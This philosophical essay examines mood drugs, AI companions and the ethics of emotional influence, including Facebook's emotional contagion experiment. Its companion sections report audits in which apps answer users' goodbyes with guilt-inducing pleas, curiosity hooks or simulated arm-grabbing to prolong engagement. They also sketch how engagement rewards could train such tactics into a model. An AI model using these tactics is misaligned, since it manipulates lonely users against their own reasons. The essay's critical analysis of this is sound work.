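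Rowland (2017) pointed out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed case doesn't remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo. Weijers had tried to avoid the bias by asking people what would be best for a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55% thought he should choose the machine. Rowland then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. They couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, but only one of the 73 said, when explaining their choice, that it made no difference.

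The two results are compatible if people value both happiness and reality. Suppose contact with reality is worth 3 points to Boris and his happiness in the real world is worth 5. His real life is then worth 8 points, which is more than a machine that offers the same 5 points of happiness but less than one that offers 9. Rowland thinks many people hold a view like this. If they are right, hedonism is false, but enough relief from misery can still make up for some loss of contact with reality.

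An "experience pill" is a closer comparison for mood drugs than Nozick's experience machine. Hindriks and Douven (2018), as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that 29% of people would accept the machine but 53% would accept the pill. The pill changes how life feels without replacing the world with a simulation, so someone who takes it keeps her real job and friends, although her feelings may not suit them. The encyclopedia therefore treats the pill as a question about whether emotions fit their circumstances, not as another version of Nozick's thought experiment. Some people may also have accepted the pill simply because pills are familiar. Still, Nozick's case against the machine relies on what people would choose, and by that standard there is no strong case against the pill.

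### Two men in Short Hills

The novelist Walker Percy gave critics of contentment an argument that doesn't require a simulated world. The bioethicist Carl Elliott presented it at the *Sixth Meeting* (2002) of the President's Council on Bioethics. Two men live in Short Hills, an affluent New Jersey suburb. Both have rewarding jobs and good relationships, and their needs are met equally well. One feels good and at home in the world, while the other feels bad and homeless. Percy asked which of them is sick and which is better off.

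A psychiatrist using a depression questionnaire would say that the first man, who feels at home, is better off. Percy thought the answer was less clear, because some situations call for alienation. The second man may have noticed that he measures his life by his sexual happiness, his body and his bank account. In that case, Elliott said, he is "a person in a predicament" rather than a patient with an illness. The first man may be in the same predicament without knowing it, so Elliott worried more about happy consumers than unhappy ones.

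Psychiatrists can partly answer this by asking how well someone functions at work and with family. Elliott replied that some jobs are demeaning and some families dysfunctional, so functioning well in them isn't always good. In Percy's novel *Love in the Ruins*, a psychiatrist invents a device that massages the brains of alienated, golf-playing Southerners until they are happy in their work again. The psychiatrist suspects that something is wrong with this but can't say exactly what.

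Elliott conceded that it was perfectly reasonable for the unhappy man to want medication, and that nobody has a right to stop an adult from moving from one normal personal style to another. But he objected to a way of thinking that treats all unhappiness as a medical problem, so that nobody asks whether the unhappiness is justified.

Percy's example shows that the happier man isn't necessarily better off, but it doesn't show that he is worse off. That depends on whether life in Short Hills is really empty, and the two men presumably disagree about this. The contented man may have found as much meaning in his children and his garden as anyone finds anywhere. Even if the alienated man is right, his unhappiness does him little good unless it leads him to change something.

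### Discontent as a spur

The President's Council argued that unpleasant feelings are often useful. Just as physical pain makes people pull a hand off a hot stove, shame at having behaved badly can make them behave better, and anxiety before an important decision can make them prepare for it. A drug that guaranteed self-esteem whatever a person did would take away these reasons to improve. Someone with complete peace of mind might also see no point in risking disappointment by falling in love or attempting something difficult.

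The Council claimed that emotional pain may make people better if it doesn't crush them. It saw nothing noble in major depression, and it said that nobody should seek out misery for its lessons. The claim leaves out people whose pain does crush them, and it matters little when someone can't do anything about the cause of their pain.

Kramer replies that a better mood can give people the energy to change their lives. The best example is Sally, his timid patient who won a promotion and married after starting Prozac. Before taking it, she had felt "angry and hurt most of the time", which gave her a reason to change her life, but she had been too frightened to act on it. Kramer thought the drug had given her the inner state of someone born with different genes and raised in a kinder world.

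A rough formula shows how both sides could be right about different people:

effort to change = dissatisfaction × confidence that trying will work

Suppose Sally's dissatisfaction is 8 out of 10 and her confidence is 0.1, so her effort, the product of the two, is 0.8. If Prozac lowers her dissatisfaction to 5 but raises her confidence to 0.6, her effort rises to 3. Someone whose confidence was already 0.6 would make less effort on the same drug, because it would only lower his dissatisfaction. Soma reduces dissatisfaction to zero, so a person makes no effort however confident they are.

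Nobody knows how many people respond as Sally did. She is one patient with a history of abuse and depression, so her response is a poor guide to how healthy people would respond. Elliott accepted that antidepressants might help Percy's alienated man take charge of his life, but he also mentioned research in which some patients became apathetic. In the escitalopram trial, healthy volunteers' choices became less sensitive to rewards, which suggests that apathy is at least possible in people without a disorder.

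Huxley later imagined a better use for drugs in *Island*, the utopian novel he published thirty years after *Brave New World*. The people of the island of Pala take moksha, a drug they call "the reality revealer", according to Vice's *The False Promise of Psychedelic Utopia*. Soma helps people avoid thinking about their lives, whereas moksha is supposed to help them see their lives clearly. Schermer, who compares the novels in *Brave New World versus Island*, thinks the dystopian picture has dominated the ethical debate about mood drugs, and that the debate shouldn't be limited to a choice between dystopia and utopia.

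The comparison weakens any argument that moves directly from "a drug that makes people feel better" to *Brave New World*. It doesn't show that a drug can produce a good society, because Pala already is one. It has little crime, and parents share the work of raising children, so its people have fewer injustices to overlook. Ordinary antidepressants don't closely resemble either of Huxley's inventions.

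### Companions for lonely people

Companies sell AI companions as a remedy for loneliness, but Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that many of these products exploit lonely people. They build on the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which people stay attached to something, such as the American dream, that promises happiness but stands in the way of it. In Muldoon and Parke's version, a lonely person becomes attached to a companion that promises a relationship but can't reciprocate.

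An AI companion may harm users in three ways. It rewards intimate disclosures with constant affirmation, which can make it harder to stop using. The relationship is also one-sided, since only the user can get hurt and only the company can change the terms. When Replika's developer briefly removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users were so upset that Reddit moderators posted suicide prevention information. Finally, the companion may replace people, so that the user loses practice at relationships that involve conflict and compromise.

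Muldoon and Parke attribute all this to an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve. They accept that companions may ease loneliness, that the interests of companies and users partly coincide, and that not every user is affected. Their argument about incentives is theoretical, and they don't measure how often the harm occurs. They also leave out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose makers have different incentives, although many people use those chatbots for company.

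This objection differs from the one about soma, which is that it satisfies people and so they stop wanting anything better. A cruel companion is objectionable because it fails to satisfy people and keeps them coming back, so it can't also have soma's effect on the same person at the same time. The evidence so far fits the cruel companion better, since chatbots bring relief for an evening but hardly change lasting loneliness, and people who are still lonely still have a reason to look for company.

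Ruth, a hypothetical retired bus driver, has lost her husband. Her town has closed the day centre where she saw her friends and cancelled the evening bus she took to visit them. She talks to an AI companion most evenings and feels better for it. Critics could say that without the companion she would be lonely enough to go and find people. Defenders can answer that with the centre and the bus gone, she has no way to do that, so refusing her the comfort would help nobody.

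The defenders are right about Ruth, at least until she has some way of meeting people. Their reply is less convincing for a student in a crowded dormitory, who could knock on a neighbour's door and might do so if the evening were a little duller. The Council's argument about discontent applies in full to the student, because the loneliness is bearable and the student can do something about it. Most users are probably somewhere between the two. How much they lose by using a companion depends mainly on what they would otherwise have done, including whether the companion replaces human contact.

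Nozick's machine supports the critics' case less than it may seem to. Ruth knows she is talking to software, and she still has her memories, her garden and whatever else is real in her life. An hour with a companion is much closer to one of Nozick's "limited doses" than to a life in the tank. His argument would apply to someone who gave up nearly everything else for the companion, or who came to believe it loved her.

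### Loneliness as a public problem

The claim about society doesn't depend on whether Ruth is better off. Muldoon and Parke argue that loneliness has public causes, including cuts to mental health services and community facilities, and that companies turn it into a market by selling AI companions to individuals. The companions then make loneliness look like a private problem for consumers to solve, which draws attention away from its causes. Elliott made a similar complaint about antidepressants, arguing that psychiatry turned people's predicaments into faults in brain chemistry.

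The President's Council feared that people who could obtain tranquillity whenever they wanted would be less prepared for the duties of citizens, and that preoccupation with how one feels could draw people away from their families and neighbourhoods. It also warned that employers and schools might come to expect people to take mood-brightening drugs to keep up.

A social harm of this kind can arise even if every user makes a sensible choice. Suppose 200 people in Ruth's town miss the day centre, and each has a 10% chance of writing to complain. The town can expect 20 letters. If companions make them all feel somewhat better and the chance falls to 4%, it can expect 8. If it takes 15 letters to get the centre reopened, the companions have probably kept it closed. Yet Ruth's use of one reduces the expected number of letters by only 0.06, so giving it up would do almost nothing to get the centre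 reopened.

For this reason the social claim is a bad argument for telling Ruth to do without. She alone would suffer from her loneliness, while any benefit would be spread over the town and would very likely never arrive. It is also unfair to ask the loneliest people to suffer for reform when comfortable people could demand the same reform without suffering. The example may also exaggerate the political value of loneliness. Lonely people are by definition short of allies, and Ruth might be more likely to write a letter on a day when she felt better. Muldoon and Parke don't test whether companion users demand less from their governments.

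More seriously, other people may treat the companions as a solution to loneliness. Officials who believe the app keeps residents content could decline to reopen the day centre, even if residents are as lonely as before. The town therefore has a duty to find out whether residents are less lonely and, if they aren't, to keep paying for places to meet.

Muldoon and Parke also describe a social harm that has little to do with contentment. Many AI companions follow an old stereotype of women as endlessly patient and available, and people who get used to such a companion may expect the same of human partners. Redesigning the companions could reduce this harm without taking away anyone's comfort.

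A companion's design could also weaken the claim that contentment reduces pressure for reform. Unlike soma, a companion can discuss the cause of unhappiness with the person who feels it. If Ruth says that her evenings are empty, then instead of telling her that the feeling will pass, it could ask what she used to do with them, find out when the town next discusses its bus routes and help her write a letter. She could feel better after that conversation and still want the day centre back.

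## When does influence on feelings become manipulation?

Suppose Ruth tells her AI companion that she has to leave for a town meeting about bus routes. The companion could wish her luck, or it could say that it will be lonely without her, and she might stay and miss the meeting. Both replies affect her feelings through words on a screen, but only the second looks like manipulation.

Philosophers have distinguished manipulation from other kinds of influence in several ways. Some ask whether the influence reaches a person through her senses or acts on her brain without her noticing. Others ask whether the influence is hidden, whether it produces mistaken attitudes, or whether the influencer cares about the other person's reasons.

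### Direct and indirect means

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in 2014 that the law should protect minds as well as bodies. Their examples of interference with a mind include spiking a restaurant's drinks with a substance that increases appetite, using subliminal images in an online shop, and secretly altering someone's brain activity through an implanted electrode (cited in Douglas and Forsberg, 2021, *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*).

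Bublitz and Merkel distinguish direct from indirect interventions. Indirect interventions, such as arguments and advertisements, work through perception and then through ordinary mental processes. Direct interventions, such as drugs, change the brain without depending on anything the person perceives or understands. They think people have more control over indirect influences, so they consider direct ones the greater threat. But they accept that direct interventions can be justified, within limits, when the person gives informed consent. Prozac's directness is therefore no objection to Larry's taking it, since he asked for it and knows what it is.

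Many people share the intuition that drugs are worse. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, gave 293 Americans a story about a programme meant to improve the behaviour of a 13-year-old bully. People were more troubled when the programme used a drug than when it didn't, though this doesn't show that the intuition is right.

Ivanković (2023), in *What (if anything) morally separates environmental from neurochemical behavioral interventions?*, tests this question on pairs of cases. In one pair, the staff of a diner paint its walls red because the colour makes people hungry, while their competitors put a tiny dose of the appetite hormone ghrelin in free drinks. In another, a doctor wears a white coat because patients trust it, while her colleague sprays the examination room with oxytocin, a hormone that increases trust. Ivanković stipulates that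 the two influences in each pair are harmless and equally strong, and that the people affected don't know about them. Most of us will probably still think worse of the ghrelin and the oxytocin.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas doubts that differences in control can explain this. As Ivanković recounts, Douglas points out that a spray could be visible, and that customers would have to keep their eyes shut to escape the red walls. They can't observe how the colour affects their appetite, just as they couldn't observe the hormone, and seeing an influence doesn't stop it from taking effect.

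Ivanković replies that knowing about an influence helps people resist some kinds more than others. A patient who has read about white coats may discount the coat before it affects her judgement. If she has read about the oxytocin, she would still need a gas mask to avoid it, and without one she could resist only after it had begun to work. This difference is modest, since knowing about red walls probably doesn't help a hungry customer much. Ivanković concludes that no single difference fully justifies the intuition, though several together may. For instance, ghrelin enters the body in the usual sense and red light doesn't, and a diner's walls must be some colour, whereas adding hormones to the drinks is optional.

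Levy, who also defended mood drugs against the charge of inauthenticity, rejects the distinction between direct and indirect means. According to his parity principle, how a change of mind affects the person matters morally, but the means of producing it does not matter in itself. He argues that an influence can pass through someone's ordinary mental processes and still take away as much control as a drug would. He also thinks that, for the foreseeable future, indirect influences will threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones, so the distinction isn't even a useful rule of thumb.

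*Against Strong Ethical Parity* (Heinrichs, 2017) distinguishes two versions of the ethical parity principle. The strong version relies on the extended mind thesis, which holds that the mind includes some things outside the body. It concludes that changing those things is ethically equivalent to changing the brain, all else being equal. The weak version treats the two as equivalent only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes outside it. Heinrichs objects that the strong version needs an unstated premise, that everything contributing to a mind has the same moral value. This premise is doubtful because Otto, a character in a well-known thought experiment, relies on a notebook, and taking it away seems less serious than destroying the part of his brain that remembers to use it.

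Levy is willing to rely on the weak version, which is enough to compare drugs and chatbots. The objection that a drug changes how people feel without giving them any reason to feel that way also applies to words that do this, but an objection to a chemical's side effects does not apply to words.

### Active and passive change

Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, take a position between Levy's and that of Bublitz and Merkel. Their subject is moral improvement, but their argument also applies to mood. They think the difference between direct and indirect means matters only because it usually coincides with the difference between active and passive interventions. An active intervention requires effort from the person changing, while a passive one produces the change without it.

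Someone in therapy for her temper has to practise what she learns, so she can notice how she is changing. If she finds she is losing a spontaneity she values, she can reject that part of the therapy or stop. A patient with electrodes implanted in his brain does not have to do anything for them to work. Focquaert and Schermer describe a 62-year-old man who became euphoric after this treatment for Parkinson's disease. He spent much of his savings on clothes and parties and took out mortgages to buy several houses. He denied that anything about him had changed, since the treatment had impaired the judgement he needed to notice it. When the stimulation was off, he admitted that his judgement had suffered.

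They don't conclude that passive changes are always wrong. Mild personality changes from SSRIs need not be a problem, and doctors can reduce the danger of larger ones by warning patients beforehand and discussing the changes with them afterwards. In *Reply to Christoph Bublitz* (2015), they also accept that every intervention, including talk therapy, begins as a physical process in the brain. They welcome Bublitz's suggestion that active participation is one aspect of control, so their remaining disagreement with him is small.

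A conversation with an affectionate chatbot is indirect, since it has no effect unless the user reads or hears the words. It also looks active, because the user writes half of it. But feeling liked takes no effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that knowing they are talking to a computer may not stop people from responding as if it had a mind. The paper calls this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with the tendency to see faces in clouds.

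If they are right, simulated affection is more like the oxytocin spray than the white coat, because people who know about it still can't avoid its influence. Flattery worked the same way in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where knowing that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken its influence. But Ruth can reread a message, show it to a friend or ask the companion to stop, which she couldn't do with a spray. How passive she is depends partly on whether she does any of this.

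But the companion's plea and its good wishes reach Ruth in the same way, so the means of influence can't explain why the plea seems worse.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator exploits some weakness in how a person makes decisions without her realising it. Persuasion, by contrast, openly gives her reasons, and coercion involves a threat she knows about. The definition fits much of what companies do online. O'Callaghan and Shiner (2025), in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference with the Right to Freedom*, similarly argue that covert online influence undermines people's mental autonomy.

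Guilt trips are a counterexample to the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Ruth's brother sighs and says he supposes he will be eating alone again. She knows what he is doing and has complained about it before, but she cancels her evening anyway. He may mind eating alone a great deal and be using her guilt openly, so a defender of the definition can't assume that he is hiding something, such as not really minding. Ivanković mentions a more extreme example from Coons and Weber, in which someone is told about a love potion and then forcibly injected with it. The warning makes things worse, because she has to watch herself succumb. This is closer to assault than to manipulation, but it shows that an influence can bypass someone's judgement without being hidden.

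The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) proposed instead that manipulators try to give people faulty attitudes: beliefs that don't fit the evidence, desires that don't fit what a person has reason to want, or emotions that don't suit the situation. Noggle judges attitudes by the influencer's own standards, so a man who frightens his sister about a danger manipulates her if he knows there is no danger, but not if he sincerely believes in it, even if he is mistaken. Kahane's affective reasons fit easily into this account. Giving someone an emotion that her situation doesn't merit is bad for her emotional life and can also wrong her.

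But people can manipulate with the truth. Suppose Ruth's will leaves her house to a neighbour who has treated her badly, and her nephew wants the house. He mentions true examples of this treatment whenever Ruth is tired, because he has noticed that this is when she is most likely to talk about changing her will. Her anger fits the facts, and he believes that it does, but he still seems to be manipulating her. Noggle could reply that the nephew's timing makes her give the neighbour's faults too much weight. But we can suppose that she used to give them too little weight and now sees them about right.

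Michael Klenk's account handles the nephew's case better. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), he argued that manipulators are careless about whether their methods reveal reasons to the people they influence. "Careless" here means indifferent, since a manipulator may plan carefully. The nephew uses true examples because they work, and he would have used false ones if they had worked better.

But people often influence each other's feelings without trying to reveal any reasons. A friend who tells Ruth a joke after a funeral chooses it because it will make her laugh. The joke doesn't give her a reason to be cheerful, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulative. Klenk could call it harmless manipulation, but then calling something manipulative would no longer be much of a criticism. A better reply is that the friend does care about Ruth's reasons, because she wouldn't tell the joke if Ruth wanted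 to be left alone. On this slightly revised account, to avoid manipulating someone, the influencer has to care whether that person has reason to welcome the influence, even if it doesn't show her any reasons.

Douglas argues in *Protecting Minds* (2026) that people have a right against some influences that change their mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. The clearest example is giving someone a mind-altering drug without consent. He also includes some psychological methods, such as subliminal images and the "loot boxes" in computer games, which contain random prizes and can strengthen the desire to keep playing. On this view, a company can wrong people through a screen as well as with a drug, which is roughly what we would expect from Levy's weak principle.

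### How companions respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users try to leave, as Ruth does. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Most don't, but users said goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations. A company that earns more when people stay can use a goodbye as a sign that a user is about to leave.

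The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatting casually for four exchanges before sending a farewell, such as a remark that it was time to head out. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish, and including it would reduce the average to 31%.

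To find out whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a farewell. Jessie answered either with a plain goodbye or with one of five manipulative replies from the audit, chosen at random. After that, people could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The table combines the results of the audit and this experiment:

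| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages per person | Further seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| The companion needs the user and will suffer | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| The user should answer a question first | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| The user will miss something by leaving | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
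| The companion physically stops the user, for example by grabbing an arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| The companion carries on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics. The experiment left out the last one.

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The most effective was a hook that aroused curiosity: "before you go, I want to say one more thing." The paper reports that manipulative farewells increased engagement "by up to 14×", measured by number of messages, but the hook kept people only about 80 seconds longer than a plain goodbye.

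Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and the researchers tested which feelings accounted for the extra chatting. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hook. Anger helped explain why they sent more messages after each of the five tactics, but not why they spent more time chatting, so the extra messages were probably in large part quick protests. One person asked Jessie, "Are you threatening me?" Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects, although some of Jessie's replies seemed designed to cause guilt.

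The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they responded politely. One participant offered to come back after eight that evening, even though Jessie had just grabbed them by the arm.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but people who got it didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than those who got a plain goodbye.

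In a third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and saw one of the replies. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. On a 100-point scale, their inclination to stop using the app was 46 after the neutral reply and 43 after the hook, but 70 after the companion said that it needed them and 74 after it grabbed their arm. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that users may not notice tactics like the hook. The participants' ratings don't quite support this, because people did recognise the hook as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but apparently didn't mind it much.

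The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's reply can delay someone who is trying to leave, but they don't fully isolate the effect of manipulation. The plain goodbye closed the conversation, while the other replies all invited a response. An innocent question, such as whether the user had far to travel, might also have kept people for a minute, but the experiments didn't include one.

These experiments also don't rule out an effect of guilt on long-term users, because participants had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. People who have talked to a companion every evening for a year may well respond differently to "I need you."

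A different weakness of the audit is that some users may have wanted a possessive character. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and users had created many of the characters on these platforms. A character who grabs the user's arm could be part of a romantic drama that people choose knowingly. This explanation is less convincing for Replika, which offers a single companion and presents it as one "who cares".

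Flourish's result shows that a companion app doesn't need these tactics to function. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted this result because Flourish is meant to improve mental health and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company formally committed to a public good as well as to profit. But one app can't show that the business model makes the difference. Chai, which carries advertising and so has a reason to keep people on the app, used far fewer of the tactics than Replika, which carries none.

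### A plea, a warm greeting and a therapist

One of the replies in the experiment was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" If manipulation has to be hidden, this reply isn't obviously manipulative, because everyone can see that it is a plea. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could answer that its purpose is hidden. A user sees an upset companion but not the company's interest in longer conversations, and she can't tell whether thousands of other people have received the same plea. It took an audit to discover how common such messages are. This is a fair answer, but it implies that a company could make the plea acceptable by publishing its reasons for using it, even though Ruth would still miss her meeting.

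Noggle's account explains more directly what is wrong with the plea, which invites Ruth to feel guilty about abandoning someone who needs her. If nobody suffers when she logs off, her guilt is unfitting, and a designer who knew this and wrote the plea anyway would be manipulating her. Her brother's case is different if he really is lonely, because some concern for him would be appropriate. On this account, the plea can count as manipulative even if it fails, since what matters is the attitude the manipulator is trying to produce. This is important because, in the experiment, guilt didn't explain why people stayed. Many seem to have answered from politeness or irritation instead.

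The plea is also manipulative on Klenk's account, but for a different reason. If the company uses the plea because it keeps people talking, the company doesn't care whether Ruth has a good reason to stay. The curiosity hook is harder to classify as manipulation on Noggle's account, because curiosity is fitting if Jessie really does have something interesting to add. Klenk's account still applies, because a company that used the hook to prolong conversations wouldn't care whether the promised remark was worth hearing. The hook also resembles a loot box, since the user has to stay to find out what she will get.

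A company might reply that nobody had to stay, because the button for ending the conversation was clearly visible. It helps here to distinguish, as Knox and colleagues do, between serving what a person wants at the moment and what she wants on reflection. Someone who has said goodbye has told the companion that she means to leave, and three-quarters of the people whose conversations the researchers read said goodbye again.

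Warmth is harder to judge. When Ruth opens the app the next evening, the companion might write that it has missed her, or that yesterday sounded like a difficult day. She knows it is software, so the most important fact isn't hidden from her, though she may not know that the company trained it to be warm, or why. On Noggle's account, "I missed you" is suspect because it encourages Ruth to feel missed when, as far as its designers know, nobody has missed her. The remark about her difficult day is kind and may well be true, so it doesn't have this fault.

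On Klenk's account, we can't tell from the words alone whether an app is manipulative. If the designers chose a warm tone because it helps people think calmly about their problems, they care about users' reasons. If they chose it only because people who feel liked come back more often, they don't care about those reasons, and even the remark about Ruth's day is part of a manipulative design. The same sentence can therefore be manipulative in one app and not in another. A compliment from a friend and the same compliment from a salesman can differ in this way too.

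Outsiders can't read a designer's mind, so they need to look at how an app behaves when the company's interests conflict with the user's. Warmth serves both during a pleasant conversation, but can serve only one of them once the user wants to leave. An app passes the test if it says a friendly goodbye when the user wants to leave, and most of the audited apps failed at least some of the time.

Suppose that Ruth sees a human therapist, who tells her that she managed the bus on her own last week and can manage the meeting too. The therapist wants to change how Ruth feels, and may not explain the technique. But Ruth came for this kind of help, and the encouragement doesn't exploit a weakness in her decision-making, so it isn't hidden influence in the relevant sense. It also isn't manipulative on Noggle's account, because the therapist is trying to correct Ruth's mistaken belief that she can't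 cope. Klenk would have no objection either, since the therapist is pointing her to a real reason for confidence.

The verdict changes if the therapist says the meeting will certainly go well while privately expecting it to go badly, because that would be an attempt to give Ruth a false belief, however kind the motive. A therapist who encouraged her to feel fragile so that she would keep booking sessions would be manipulating her on all three accounts. An influence isn't acceptable just because it comes from a professional, or from a human being. A companion could also remind Ruth about the bus. If its designers had made it do so because such reminders help people judge what they can manage, none of the three accounts would give us a reason to treat its encouragement differently from the therapist's.

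### Manipulation without intent

These verdicts assume that somebody meant to influence Ruth. Noggle and Klenk both define manipulation partly by what the manipulator is trying to do, but a language model may not be trying to do anything. One objection is that a model without intentions could affect people's feelings, as a sad song can, but could not manipulate them.

Freire and colleagues give this objection some support. They warn that fluent language isn't good evidence of a mind, and they call a system an "agentic tool" if it can pursue goals people have specified without having human-like intentions or moral responsibility. On this view, it would be a mistake to blame the companion for its plea the way Ruth might blame her brother.

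The simplest reply is that the people who build the system have intentions. If a company instructs its characters to plead with users who say goodbye, the company is manipulating those users, just as the nephew would be manipulating Ruth if he hired an actor to turn her against her neighbour. But De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether any company did this. They say the behaviour could also have come from training, and that the designers may not know how common it is.

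Training can produce a manipulative reply that nobody planned. Knox and colleagues list several possible causes of harmful traits in companions, including commercial incentives and training objectives that don't match users' interests. They give the example of XiaoIce, a popular Chinese chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. Their account of how such causes lead to harm is a set of hypotheses, as they say themselves, but the basic mechanism is easy to describe. One standard way of training a model on rewards, while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour, has this effect on its choice between replies A and B:

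new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((reward for A − reward for B) ÷ β)

β determines how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose the reward is the number of seconds a user stays after saying goodbye. In the first experiment, this was 98 for the curiosity hook and 16 for the plain goodbye. If β is 15 and the model initially uses the hook in 1% of its farewells, it will use it in about 70% after training, even if nobody invented the tactic or noticed it. The starting rate and the value of β are illustrative, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't investigate how any of the six apps trains its model.

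A model trained like this would use the hook often because it keeps people talking, even if the model didn't intend that effect. Similarly, some orchids attract male wasps by resembling female ones. Biologists call this deception, although the orchid intends nothing and the resemblance exists because it attracts wasps. In the same sense, we can call a reply manipulative if training has favoured it for keeping people online, whether or not they have reason to stay.

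Klenk's account is the easiest to extend to such cases. A reward that counts only seconds is the same whether or not the user has a meeting to go to, so the system is indifferent to her reasons by design. Noggle's account requires someone with an opinion about which attitudes are fitting, which a reward formula can't have. On his account, the plea would become manipulation only when someone at the company understood what it did and kept it. That seems too late for the users who had already received it, which is a good reason to prefer some version of Klenk's account for AI.

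Not every plea will have this history, however. Knox and colleagues also include training data as a possible cause. A model that has learned from novels and online role-play might beg a user to stay simply because lovers in stories do. It would be misleading to call such a plea manipulative at first, since the model doesn't make it because it keeps people talking, but it could harm Ruth just as much.

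The company's responsibility then depends on what it knows or could easily have found out. De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 short conversations per app to find these replies, and a company can run the same check on its own product. It can also measure how long people stay after saying goodbye. If it finds that a plea delays them and keeps the plea for that reason, it is manipulating its users, wherever the words came from.

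## May a feed change people's moods without asking them?

Larry, the car salesman who wants Prozac, gets to decide whether to take it. Suppose his colleague Denise instead puts a mood-lifting drug in the showroom's coffee every morning and tells nobody. The drug is mild and has no side effects. The staff quarrel less, and everyone who drinks the coffee feels better, including Larry, who would have agreed if Denise had asked him.

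Most people would still say that Denise has wronged her colleagues, even though they all feel better. Her interference with their bodies may be part of the reason. Douglas and Forsberg quote a medical law text according to which touching a person without her consent, "however benevolently", is on the face of it unlawful. But her colleagues would have almost as much reason to complain if Denise got the same effect by playing a sound too faint for anyone to notice, so bodily interference can't be the whole explanation.

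A better explanation is that she made a decision that belonged to them. Omar, another salesman, buried his father last week and doesn't want to be cheerful at work. A third colleague is deciding whether to resign, and would give her good mood less weight if she knew it came from the coffee. Because Denise kept the drug secret, neither of them can refuse it or allow for its effect. She could have helped Larry just as much with a second, labelled pot. Larry has less to complain about than Omar, but Denise took the decision away from him too.

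Social media feeds also change people's moods without asking, but they differ from the coffee in two ways that might excuse this. The people who design a feed usually want clicks and viewing time, so any change in mood is a by-product. Users also know, at least roughly, that a company has arranged the posts. The first excuse did not apply for one week in 2012, when Facebook altered some users' feeds to test whether this would change their moods.

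### Facebook's contagion experiment

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 people who used the site in English. It varied how much emotion they saw in their News Feed, the page that shows posts from friends. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) described the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. (Adam Kramer worked at Facebook and is not the psychiatrist who wrote about Prozac.)

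Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. The News Feed then left out some positive posts for one group of users and some negative posts for another. Each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number, but it stayed visible on the page of the friend who wrote it. Two control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random. The study needed two because 47% of posts contained positive words and only 22% contained negative ones, so removing positive posts left a much emptier feed.

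They then counted the emotional words in people's own posts. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06.

The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, while the difference in the antidepressant trials was 0.51. With an effect of 0.02, only 50.8% of people would be beyond the control group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

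The experiment may have changed what people wrote without changing their mood. They might have used fewer happy words just to match their friends' tone. The researchers replied that copying alone can't explain why people wrote more positive words after seeing fewer negative ones. This is a fair point, but the researchers never asked participants how they felt.

The experiment was worse than Denise's coffee in one respect, because the researchers predicted that people who saw fewer positive posts would become less positive. For that group, the experiment was more like slipping a mild depressant into the pot.

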